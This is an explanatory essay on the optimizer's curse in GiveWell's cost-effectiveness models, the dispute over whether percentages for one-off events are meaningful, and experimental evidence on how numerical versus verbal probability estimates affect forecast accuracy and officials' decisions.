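GiveWell had warned donors about unreliable estimates in 2011, but in 2022 Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, argued that its own method favoured programmes with such estimates. GiveWell gave each programme a single best guess and compared it with a bar. If the inputs were noisy, Haber said, the programmes that cleared the bar would tend to be those whose errors made them look better than they were, and more uncertain programmes could have larger errors. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) sets out his argument and replies to it.

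Suppose a funder's bar is ten times the value of giving people cash, and a large number of programmes are all really worth eight times. If the estimates for half of them have errors with a standard deviation of 1, about 2% of that half will clear the bar. If the errors for the other half have a standard deviation of 4, about 31% of that half will. Almost everything the funder pays for then comes from the more uncertain half, although every programme's true value is below the bar.

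Haber proposed running a probabilistic sensitivity analysis of each model and ranking programmes by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th, which four fifths of the runs exceed. Other entrants, including Alex Bates and Hannah Rokebrand and her colleagues, wanted such analyses because they would show readers how uncertain the estimates were and which inputs most needed research.

GiveWell illustrated the method with a simplified model of a campaign to distribute bed nets in Uganda. Its best guess was that the campaign did 18 times as much good as cash, but a quarter of the simulated results fell below 7 times and a quarter above 27 times. The share of young children who die of malaria each year had one of the widest ranges of any input, from 0.3% to 0.9%, with a best guess of 0.6%. GiveWell was also unsure how much of the work other funders would have paid for anyway, so it deducted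 33%, with a range from 14% to 58%.

A simulation like this measures uncertainty but doesn't correct the optimizer's curse. If an input's range is centred on a lucky trial result, the simulated results will centre on a lucky figure too. In Haber's proposal, the penalty for spread would have counteracted the curse.

The penalty partly substitutes for a prior, and nobody has to state one. Suppose programme A has an estimate of 12 times cash and an error of 2, and programme B has an estimate of 20 and an error of 12. If the results follow a bell curve, A's 20th percentile is 10.3 and B's is 9.9, so Haber's rule ranks A slightly higher. A Bayesian who expected programmes to average 5, with a standard deviation of 5, would adjust A to 11.0 and B to 7.2, and would also choose A. One who expected the same average but a standard deviation of 20 would adjust them to 11.9 and 16.0, and would choose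 B. Haber's rule ranks A higher regardless of how much the funder believes programmes differ.

### GiveWell's reply

GiveWell accepted that the curse would be a serious problem if it put raw study results into its models, but said it mostly avoided this by lowering the inputs it doubted. For example, it cut the effect of deworming on income by 87% because no other study had replicated the result and the effects on schooling were modest. For vitamin A supplements, it kept 74% of the effect reported by a review of trials. For preventive malaria drugs, it used the result nearly unchanged because it thought the trials were good and consistent.

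If the inputs already reflect what GiveWell believes, ranking by a lower percentile would penalise the same uncertainty twice. titotal agrees that deworming should not get both the 87% cut and a further correction for the same lucky trial. GiveWell could remove its cuts and adjust the final figure instead, as Karnofsky's formula does. GiveWell rejected this because its staff have a better sense of how much a deworming pill could plausibly raise a person's income than of how cost-effective a whole deworming programme should be.

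GiveWell also reported cases in which its staff had not been sceptical enough. To estimate how much insecticide resistance reduces the effect of bed nets, they had averaged each country's laboratory tests on mosquitoes. The tests were so noisy that results in many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. The averages implied a reduction of 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. All else equal, this would make nets look more than twice as cost-effective in Nigeria, and GiveWell thought it might have directed too little money to Chad as a result.

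A GiveWell model of rotavirus vaccination had a similar fault. It estimated the share of diarrhoea deaths the vaccine could prevent in each region by dividing one published count of deaths by another. The result was 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi and only 2% in the Indian state of Bihar, even though a trial in India had found that the vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%. Splitting data by age, region and disease leaves fewer cases behind each figure, so the figures vary more by chance. A funder who picks the region with the highest estimate is therefore likely to pick one where chance has raised the estimate.

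In its reply, GiveWell promised to make its adjustments more consistent and publish more ranges. It has since published some ranges, including for its grants to Indian deworming campaigns. But it said it would keep ranking programmes by its best guess and did not expect the ranges to change its grants much. It also uses other checks, such as expert opinion and the track record of the organisation running a programme. It consulted decision-makers in finance and philanthropy, and none said they would ever rely entirely on a model.

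According to titotal, GiveWell still made no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse as of early 2026. titotal thought GiveWell handled the problem better than any other group in effective altruism but doubted that its defence was complete, because GiveWell seemed to adjust each programme separately without accounting for the effect of choosing between them.

Smith and Winkler showed that a correct Bayesian adjustment removes the optimizer's curse without any extra term for the number of options, because each adjusted estimate already allows for how much luck it is likely to contain. GiveWell could therefore safely rank programmes by their adjusted estimates if its adjustments were right. But it makes them by judgement, and some will be too small. Programmes whose estimates it adjusted too little will tend to rise to the top, so choosing the highest estimate favours errors in the adjustments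 as well as errors in the data.

### Where the prior comes from

Chris Smith was the point person for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses during most of his two and a half years there. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, which he wrote after leaving, argues that a Bayesian correction usually needs a sound prior that nobody has. An organisation with a long record of both predicted and measured results could calculate one, but most philanthropic programmes have no such record, and many of the causes that interest effective altruists are too new to have one.

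Smith says that if asked how likely someone is to build a working emulation of a whole human brain in his lifetime, he might start with 1 in 10,000, switch to 1 in 100 and settle on 1 in 1,000. He does not think people should use a number produced this way in a formula just as they would use the odds of a coin toss. He also argues that a state of ignorance is not itself a probability distribution. People often respond to ignorance by treating all the possibilities as equally likely, which Smith thinks works very well in some situations and terribly in others.

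Karnofsky had expected part of this objection. He conceded in 2011 that nobody could say whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from deworming charities, health charities or charities in general, and that nobody had the averages for these groups. He preferred to adjust by intuition, which he thought took in far more information than he could write down. Smith agreed that intuitions deserve weight but denied that this was a Bayesian adjustment. He argued that people who can describe a prior can put it in the formula, and that otherwise they are just thinking critically. He thought calling the adjustment Bayesian gave donors unwarranted confidence, and advised looking at a decision through several different models and favouring projects whose results someone will be able to observe. Ben-Haim also asks where the distributions would come from, and turns to decision rules that don't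 need them.

Smith's objection is strongest where a cause has few comparable cases. An evaluator with many estimates of similar programmes can learn something about the prior from those estimates. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates equals the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. In titotal's first simulation, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 112, so an evaluator who knows that the errors have a standard deviation of 50 can work out that the true values have a standard deviation of 100. Gelman notes that his own paper on the problem and Smith and Winkler's both use hierarchical Bayesian methods, which can be used to learn about a prior from a group of estimates in this way.

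The difficulty is then to estimate how large the errors are. If their standard deviation were really 90, the same spread of estimates would mean that true values varied by only 66, and the correct weight on each estimate would be 0.35 instead of 0.8. titotal lists further complications. Errors may be correlated, which would make the usual correction too strong. Fat tails in the errors make the curse worse, while fat tails in the true values make it milder. Evaluators also often re-examine their top candidates, which removes some of the luck before anyone applies a correction.

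Karnofsky's example shows how much the prior can matter. The table gives the adjusted value of an estimate of 10 for different guesses about the spread of a prior with mean 0.

| Standard deviation of the error | Prior standard deviation 1 | Prior standard deviation 3 | Prior standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.0 |

The prior hardly matters when the estimate is good, so people who disagree about the prior will reach nearly the same figure. But when the estimate is poor, changing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises the result fiftyfold. The adjustment still keeps people from trusting the poor estimate too much, but anyone who reports 0.1 as the answer is being falsely precise about the prior instead.

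GiveWell's cut to the deworming effect has the same weakness. GiveWell keeps 13% of the measured gain in income. Keeping 20% would raise the estimated gain by about half, and keeping 7% would nearly halve it. GiveWell believes the cut makes its model more accurate but says it cannot know, because nobody observes the true effect.

A rough adjustment can still improve a decision. In titotal's simulation with speculative programmes, the errors in those programmes' estimates have a standard deviation of 200, but on average any guess above about 120 is enough to put the best-looking grounded programme ahead. An evaluator who guessed 150 would usually make the right choice, even though they would expect the best-looking speculative programme to save about 120 lives when it would save about 80.

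## Whether percentages for one-off events carry information

An evaluator guessing a prior for a deworming charity can look at other charities, but someone estimating the chance that people will land on Mars before 2050 has no earlier landings to count. Critics doubt that a percentage means anything for such an event, which will either happen or not. Forecasters have begun to answer with evidence, because there are now enough forecasts of one-off events for researchers to check how accurate they are.

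### The objection to made-up numbers

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, critical rationalists in Popper's tradition who host the podcast *Increments*, object when people compare a made-up number for an unrepeatable event with a measured frequency. An insurer who says that 1% of houses in a district burn down each year has counted fires, while someone who gives a 1% chance of war next year may have counted nothing. Yet anyone can multiply both figures by a number of deaths and rank the results, and a reader can't tell from the percentages which one came from data.

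In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, one of a series of letters to a defender of subjective probability, Masrani rejects probabilities that have no counts or simulations behind them. He works on Bayesian methods in machine learning and does not object to those methods. His example comes from *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the overall view of experts that AI has something like a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that the chance is 0.00001%. A third expert then says it is over a thousand times greater than one half, which is impossible for a probability. Masrani says nobody has learned anything, because each speaker has offered a belief instead of an argument, and people can defend any number that way.

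He also denies that there is a true value for such a number to match. Anyone can measure a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but the next ten years will happen only once, with or without a war between North and South Korea that kills more than 1,000 people. He thinks forecasts are especially hopeless when the outcome depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. Halley's comet will return whatever people discover, but Malthus's prediction of mass starvation depended on what people would learn later, and so do predictions about superintelligent AI.

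Defenders usually point to calibration. Of the predictions Scott Alexander made in 2019, 31 of the 37 at 80% came true (84%), as did 12 of the 17 at 70% (71%). Masrani accepts that this is a good record but says it describes Alexander's sense of his own confidence. A few hundred pub quiz questions would have revealed the same thing without a year's wait. The record is also too short to support fine distinctions, since Alexander's long-run success rate for predictions at 80% could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 92%.

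### Choosing what to count

The insurer's 1% also depends on a judgement, because somebody chose the district as the reference class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that this choice is a problem for rival accounts of probability as well, although people often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. The classical account divides the possibilities into equally likely cases, and someone has to choose how to divide them. A propensity account defines probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to say which features make up the set-up. A subjectivist who asks people to match their beliefs to known frequencies has to say which frequencies.

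A subjectivist who requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent never has to pick a reference class. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should let such a probability guide their actions. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. The chance of a fire given that a house is brick and the chance given that its owner smokes are then different quantities that don't conflict. He concedes that a smoker who owns a brick house still has to decide which one to act on.

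The same dispute has come up in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors read probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the real difficulty remains, because the doctor must still decide which facts about the patient should affect the probability.

Hájek's argument weakens both sides, because Masrani can't clearly distinguish numbers that come from data from those that come from judgement, and his opponents can't avoid choosing a reference class by saying that they are only reporting a belief. The insurer is still better placed, because next year's fires will show whether it chose a good reference class.

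### Alexander's defence

Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten begins by arguing that percentages express differences in likelihood more easily than words do. People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Pluto would take extraordinary luck, while reaching Andromeda would take new physics. A space agency that wanted to express this difference in words would need more phrases and would have to make sure everyone read them the same way. Percentages provide a hundred steps that people already understand. If the agency would plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, calling both "unlikely" leaves out information it needs.

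In his view, giving a number implies no more evidence than using the phrase did. He compares it to answering "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism and whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of excellent studies support the first "no", while the second rests on nobody ever having suggested such a thing. People use the same word for both, just as he would use 50% for a fair coin and for a process he knows nothing about.

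Alexander's most testable argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of highly rated forecasters. In his example, they put the chance that Congress impeaches Joe Biden at 17%. An oil trader who thinks an impeachment would move prices will do better in the long run by using Samotsvety's numbers than by using random ones or adding 5% to each of theirs. So 17% has a property that an arbitrary number such as 38% lacks, and Alexander thinks it is natural to describe that property by calling 17% the chance of the event. He lets anyone with a metaphysical objection call it a "shmrobability" instead, provided they use it in exactly the same way.

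That is a fair answer to the claim that one-off events have no objective probability, because a trader doesn't need one to profit. It is a weaker answer to the shouting match. Alexander says that quoting the 20% chance of catastrophe given by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming. People learn that an expert finds certain arguments convincing, and they can then read those arguments. But Samotsvety's 17% is worth using because the team has been right about similar questions, whereas Ord's experts have no record of predicting what AI will do over a century.

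Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but he still thinks a number is the best way to state a lightly held opinion. He says complete ignorance about whether AI could destroy the world would justify a probability of 50%. In his view, people who find that absurd must already know something, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

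### Masrani and Chugg's reply

Masrani and Chugg answered the essay in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their podcast. They say they are not defending frequentism. They call it "insane" for 50% to mean both that two outcomes are equally likely and that the speaker has no idea, and they think Alexander's usage makes communication worse. They also quote Michael Story, who has written about forecasting, on the pandemic. Story says the British government adviser Dominic Cummings found that some of the most useful material he received explained in words what was happening. A minister facing an outbreak needs to know how the virus spreads and what would stop it, and a percentage for future case numbers provides neither. This is a good reason to ask forecasters to explain their reasoning as well as give a percentage.

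Another objection is that a calibrated record gives only a marginal guarantee, which covers the average of all the occasions on which a forecaster said 20%, and not a conditional guarantee, which would hold for each kind of question. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events, 50 involving elections and 50 involving coups, and 3 of the election events and 17 of the coup events happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, because 20 of the 100 events happened, but 20% was much too high for the elections and much too low for the coups. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that people who make many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem of choosing a reference class, although the tools can't solve it for an individual case. They don't help someone who faces a single question of a new kind.

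Alexander and Masrani also disagree about whether people can do without probabilities at all. Alexander once imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. If the president alerts the military but not the banana plantations, Alexander argued, he must think the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replies that the president thinks up options and criticises them, and immediately rejects alerting the plantations because it would accomplish nothing. Similarly, when a friend was wondering whether to quit his job, he and Masrani looked for other options, such as going part-time or taking leave, instead of weighing the original two. Looking for better options is good advice, but the claim that alerting the plantations would accomplish nothing is itself an unquantified judgement about what the aliens are likely to want.

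The pub-quiz argument also has a gap. To do better than someone who announces the same chance of rain every morning, a forecaster has to give higher probabilities to events that later happen than to those that don't, and self-knowledge alone is not enough for that. A good forecasting score is evidence that someone knows which political events are coming, just as a good quiz score shows that someone knows history. Experiments are needed to show how precise that knowledge is.

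### What rounding costs

From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to compete in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The questions were about one-off events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts on 380 of these questions, from 1,832 people who had each made at least 25 predictions in a year. People could enter any whole percentage, but 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten and 25% were other multiples of five.

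The researchers then divided the probability scale into bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin and calculated how much the Brier scores worsened. With three equal bins, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. Forecasts about the same event tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers averaged the scores on each question and treated the 380 questions as their sample.

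The table shows the average loss of accuracy. The official phrases are the seven now recommended to US intelligence analysts, and their bins are narrower at the ends of the scale than in the middle.

| Forecasters | Official phrases | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
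| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Nearly everyone lost accuracy, and the superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost the most. Even untrained volunteers working alone knew more than "likely" or "unlikely" could express. So, at least for the kind of question these people faced, a 6-in-10 chance does differ from a 7-in-10 chance, which Lowenthal had doubted.

The 562% figure for superforecasters is so large because their original scores were close to zero, which made even a modest increase large in proportion. If a forecaster says 2% for events that happen 2% of the time, the Brier score averages 0.0196. Moving the forecast to 3%, the middle of the lowest official phrase, worsens the score by 0.5%, and moving it to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bins, worsens it by 13%. With three bins the forecast becomes 17% and the score more than doubles,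 and with two bins it becomes 25% and the score nearly quadruples. A few questions with tiny original errors can dominate an average of such percentages. The median loss for superforecasters was 142% with two bins and only 1.7% with the official phrases.

Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. This is clearly true for superforecasters. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into seven equal bins, superforecasters' scores became 86% worse on average for forecasts below 15%, compared with 1.8% worse for forecasts near 50%. Ordinary forecasters were less reliable at the extremes. Rounding their forecasts below 15% made the average score 3.4% worse but the median score 0.5% better, which suggests that many of them were slightly overconfident.

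Education, numeracy and thinking style did not predict who could usefully make finer distinctions between probabilities once the researchers had controlled for overall accuracy. Working in a team helped, as did an hour of training.

Everybody in the tournament gave numbers, and the researchers coarsened them afterwards, so the results don't show how well people would forecast if they thought in phrases from the start. They also don't show how readers respond to a number or a phrase. The volunteers may differ from professional analysts.

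The forecasts were also short-range, made on average 76 days before the question closed. To check whether easy forecasts explained the results, the researchers excluded 109,240 that were within 5 points of certainty and came in the last two weeks. They split the rest into three equal groups by time to resolution and found broadly similar results in each. The benefit of precision is therefore not limited to the last few days before an event, but these results don't show whether it extends to forecasts that look years ahead.

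### What one digit is worth

Seven bins are still much coarser than single percentage points. The value of the last digit follows from the formula for the Brier score. If an event has a probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right is the error that remains even when the forecast probability is correct, and the second is the error added when it is wrong. If the correct probability is 17%, a forecast of 17% scores 0.1411 on average. A forecast of 20% adds 0.03², or 0.0009, which makes the score about 0.6% worse. The penalty for small random errors in a forecast grows with the square of their size, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Precision of sets of forecasts*. Halving the error therefore removes three quarters of the penalty, and the first few steps towards precision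 improve the score far more than the last.

Alexander says that a client who rounds Samotsvety's 17% forecast to 20%, or inverts it to 83%, will end up with a less well-calibrated number. Inverting the forecast worsens the expected score by 0.4356, about 480 times as much as rounding it does.

Suppose someone offers the oil trader a bet that pays $1 million if the impeachment happens, at a random price between zero and $1 million. A trader who estimates 20% when the true probability is 17% makes a mistake only when the price is between $170,000 and $200,000. That happens 3% of the time and costs $15,000 on average, so the extra digit is worth $450 per offer. A trader who estimates 83% loses about $218,000 per offer. The $450 would matter to a firm that makes thousands of such trades. A government deciding once whether to prepare for an impeachment could ignore the difference, unless its threshold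 for preparing fell between 17% and 20%.

The last digit of a probability is harder to verify than to use, since it takes hundreds of independent forecasts to tell 17% from 20%. Friedman and colleagues estimated how many bins each person's record could support by finding the smallest number at which rounding no longer clearly reduced accuracy. The average superforecaster reached 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. Their regression implies between three and four bins for an ordinary forecaster of average skill. These estimates are cautious, since a longer record could have revealed finer distinctions. But they don't establish Alexander's claim that when a superforecaster says 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than to 20%. That extra precision may well be real, but few people will ever make enough forecasts to prove it.

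Very small probabilities need separate treatment because the Brier score barely changes when they are wrong. If the right figure is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the expected score rises by only 0.00008, less than a tenth of the penalty for saying 20% when the right figure is 17%. But an analyst who multiplies that 1% by a number of lives gets an answer ten times too large. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the penalty for the same mistake is more than twice that for saying 20% instead of 17%. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent Brier score but give probabilities that are useless for comparing unlikely catastrophes.

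### Forecasts of up to 25 years

Few good records exist for longer periods. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined earlier studies of such forecasts and found them hard to learn from. Many forecasters had worded their predictions too vaguely to score, and others had predicted quantities that nobody was measuring reliably by the time the date arrived. Open Philanthropy had also commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

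One small data set avoids most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last answers became available in 2022. They had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

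Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. Both groups were almost equally well calibrated, but the specialists scored better because they more accurately distinguished countries that would declare weapons from those that wouldn't. They also beat a formula that used the actual rate of change for the period as every country's probability, which nobody could have known at the time.

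Expertise did not help with borders. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance, although both groups beat the formula. As the forecast period lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. In an earlier project with horizons of one to five years, Tetlock found that experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation when predicting changes of leader or economic indicators. How far ahead people can forecast evidently depends on the subject, so a good record on one long-range question is weak evidence that forecasts on another will be accurate.

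*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock's group, measured how well people ranked the possibilities. Given one country that declared nuclear weapons within 25 years and one that didn't, specialists rated the first as more likely to do so about 97% of the time and generalists 89% of the time, with ties counting as half. The group thought these results reflected a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. For example, it didn't take much insight to rate Pakistan and North Korea above Sweden.

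The samples were also tiny. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) accounted for all the declarations. The forecasters had to answer in tenths, and Tetlock and colleagues report that 65% of answers were zero because Tetlock had told people to round down anything closer to zero than to 10%. Someone who thought a country had a 4% chance therefore gave the same answer as someone who thought it had none. The results are good evidence that people can sort some countries into more and less likely over 25 years, but they can't show whether anyone knew the difference between 4% and 1%.

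Over long periods that difference can grow large. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 2% a year it is 87%. Two forecasters who gave these annual figures would differ by more than 20 points over the century, even though no one could use their records to tell the annual figures apart. Forecasters who take shortcuts can make much larger errors, since adding the 1% annual figure a hundred times gives 100% and averaging it gives 1%. In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years, and those forecasts can't be fully scored until 2097.

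### Where the extra digit is earned

The case for percentages is strongest for questions that resolve within about a year and are of a kind the forecaster has answered many times. On such questions, a skilled forecaster who says 30% instead of 20% is conveying something true about the event, so Masrani is wrong to say that a number not based on a count measures only the speaker's feelings. In the middle of the scale, steps of five or ten points capture most of what even good forecasters know. Giving estimates to the nearest point does little harm there, and it can help someone who places many large bets or pools the forecasts of many skilled people.

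Extra digits matter more near 0% and 100%, and good forecasters can justify finer estimates there, but only up to a point. If a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 0.1% chance each and none of them happens, that record barely rules out a true rate of 1%. Ruling out 0.1% in favour of something smaller would take about 3,000 such events, again with none happening. Hardly anyone has a record like that for wars or pandemics, so a figure such as 0.03% for one of them needs support from a count of past cases or a tested model. For events decades away, existing records justify at most a rough ranking in steps of about ten percentage points, and only on subjects where forecasters have done well.

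None of these records cover human extinction caused by AI. The outcome depends on discoveries that nobody has made, and a good score on elections doesn't show that a forecaster can judge it. Masrani's objection holds here, and no evidence supports choosing 17% over 20%. But a person who says "unlikely" has no better record on the question than one who says 10%, and reveals less about what they believe.

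## How numbers change the judgement of those who read and give them

When someone calls a catastrophe "unlikely", readers have to guess the probability, and their guesses differ. In 1951 US intelligence officers wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-bloc neighbours was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the heads of the office that wrote this, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

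In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed giving fixed meanings to phrases that express probability. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12. Richards Heuer, another CIA veteran, later described a test in which 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, assigned percentages to such phrases. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the others.

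Fixing the meaning of a probability word helps only readers who know that meaning and use it when they read. The seven official phrases that US analysts used in the 2010s divided the scale into equal steps, which put "unlikely" at about 35%. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled studies of how people read such words and found a value of 16% for "unlikely". They found 85% for "very likely" and 86% for "almost certain", so the top two steps of the scale were practically the same to an ordinary reader. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built vocabularies from evidence about what people take the words to mean. Readers understood these better than the official lists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and of US and British intelligence. Kent's idea of fixing the meanings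 can therefore work better than it has if the definitions follow usage.

Whether forecasts are given in words or numbers also affects how people combine them. Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, describe earlier work in which people heard forecasts from two advisers. Those who heard two verbal forecasts, such as "rather likely" twice, were more likely than those who heard two numbers to end up with a judgement more extreme than either forecast. A more extreme judgement is reasonable if the advisers have separate evidence, but not if both have read the same report.

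### Officials who read numbers

Critics expect numerical estimates to embolden decision-makers, because a percentage looks as if it was measured and people often prefer to gamble when they know the odds. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman and colleagues tested this on 407 students at two US military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

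At the National War College, 208 students read three invented scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. A randomly chosen half saw the risks described in words, and the other half saw percentages. The researchers also varied whether the odds looked good, middling or bad. The students then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. At Air University, 199 students read only the middling version of the hostage scenario, in which the Islamic State (ISIS) is holding three American aid workers in Syria.

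The table shows the odds in that version. The last column, which the participants did not see, gives Mosteller and Youtz's figures for how people usually read each phrase.

| Claim | Phrase shown | Percentage shown | Usual reading of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, soldiers can bring them out alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| ISIS will wound or kill US soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
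| The raid will harm civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |
| ISIS will kill the hostages if the raid fails | Almost certainly | 95% | 86% |

At Air University, average support for the raid was 5.33 among students who read words and 4.52 among those who read numbers, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. Support for waiting was higher with numbers, at 4.11 compared with 3.14. On Mechanical Turk, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points across all the scenarios. At the National War College the overall drop was only 0.10, which could easily be chance, although support for the middling hostage raid fell by 0.92. Friedman and colleagues found no sign in either population that good odds attracted more support as percentages than as words, as they should have if numbers simply made whatever the analysts said more persuasive. Participants who saw numbers were only slightly more confident in their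 decisions, and that difference could also be chance.

This is good evidence against the claim that percentages make officials rash, but weaker evidence that they make officials wiser. Each number in the table either matches the usual reading of its phrase or is less favourable to the raid. Students who read "unlikely" may have imagined half the risk to civilians that the others were given as a number, although a diagram did show them where each phrase stood on the scale. Numbers also let people multiply 65% by 80% to get a 52% chance of a successful rescue, which sounds less inviting than "likely" followed by "very likely". The experiment can't separate these explanations from a dislike of acting on figures. An invented raid also has no right answer, so nobody can say whether the extra caution was an improvement.

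Both versions also told readers that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, a warning that usually doesn't accompany a percentage in a headline.

### Officials who had to give numbers

The same researchers then had the 208 students at the National War College and 1,561 people on Mechanical Turk make their own estimates on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014 and whether Syria's president would be dead or out of the country within six months. Some answered in percentages and others chose from the seven official phrases.

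To compare the two groups' Brier scores, Friedman and colleagues had to turn the phrases into numbers. For each question, they averaged all the percentages that fell within a phrase's official range. They assigned that average both to the people who had chosen the phrase and to those who had given a percentage in its range, so giving a more precise percentage within the range could not raise or lower anyone's score.

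Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, and on Mechanical Turk the difference was 11%. People who used percentages did worse because they were too certain. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for the phrases, and people who gave numbers chose the ends of the scale far more often. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a person who is nearly sure starts from 100% and comes down to 95% or 90%, while someone choosing from a list may settle for "very likely", which covers much lower probabilities.

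Weak performers accounted for most of the gap. Leaving out the worst-scoring quarter of each group shrank it to 5% for officials and 3% for the others. Among people who scored above the median, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The gap also depends on how one translates the phrases into numbers. It falls to 6% for officials and 4% on Mechanical Turk when Mosteller and Youtz's readings replace the official ranges. Part of the effect may therefore come from the official ranges themselves. If people save "almost certain" for things they would put at 98%, they will choose it less often than the official range implies, and their answers will look less confident than they are.

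*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports on a much larger group, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, surveyed between 2015 and 2023. The group probably includes some of the same students. Statements that the officials called 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When they gave 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Two thirds of those who used percentages would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

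Officials who used phrases instead of numbers were also overconfident. Of the statements they called "almost certain", 32% were false, compared with 38% of the statements that officials using numbers put at 95%. Phrases did better for unlikely statements. Those given a "remote chance" of being true were true 12% of the time, within the phrase's official range, whereas those rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. Friedman concludes that officials have much the same biases in either format. That is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which numbers made an existing fault somewhat worse.

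Officials' answers also depended on which way round a question was asked. Half of them might estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, while the rest estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100%. They added up to 110% across 280 such pairs, so the wording alone raised a typical answer by about five points. A single percentage point therefore means little in an estimate from someone who has answered only one version of a question.

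Numbers make overconfidence easy to measure, and telling people about it helps. In some sessions, Friedman gave randomly chosen officials a page about how overconfident earlier participants had been, on which they spent an average of two minutes. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen the page, and nearly all the gain came from giving less extreme answers. Always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.250, so the officials who read the page were still too sure of themselves. They took the test straight after reading it, so the result doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

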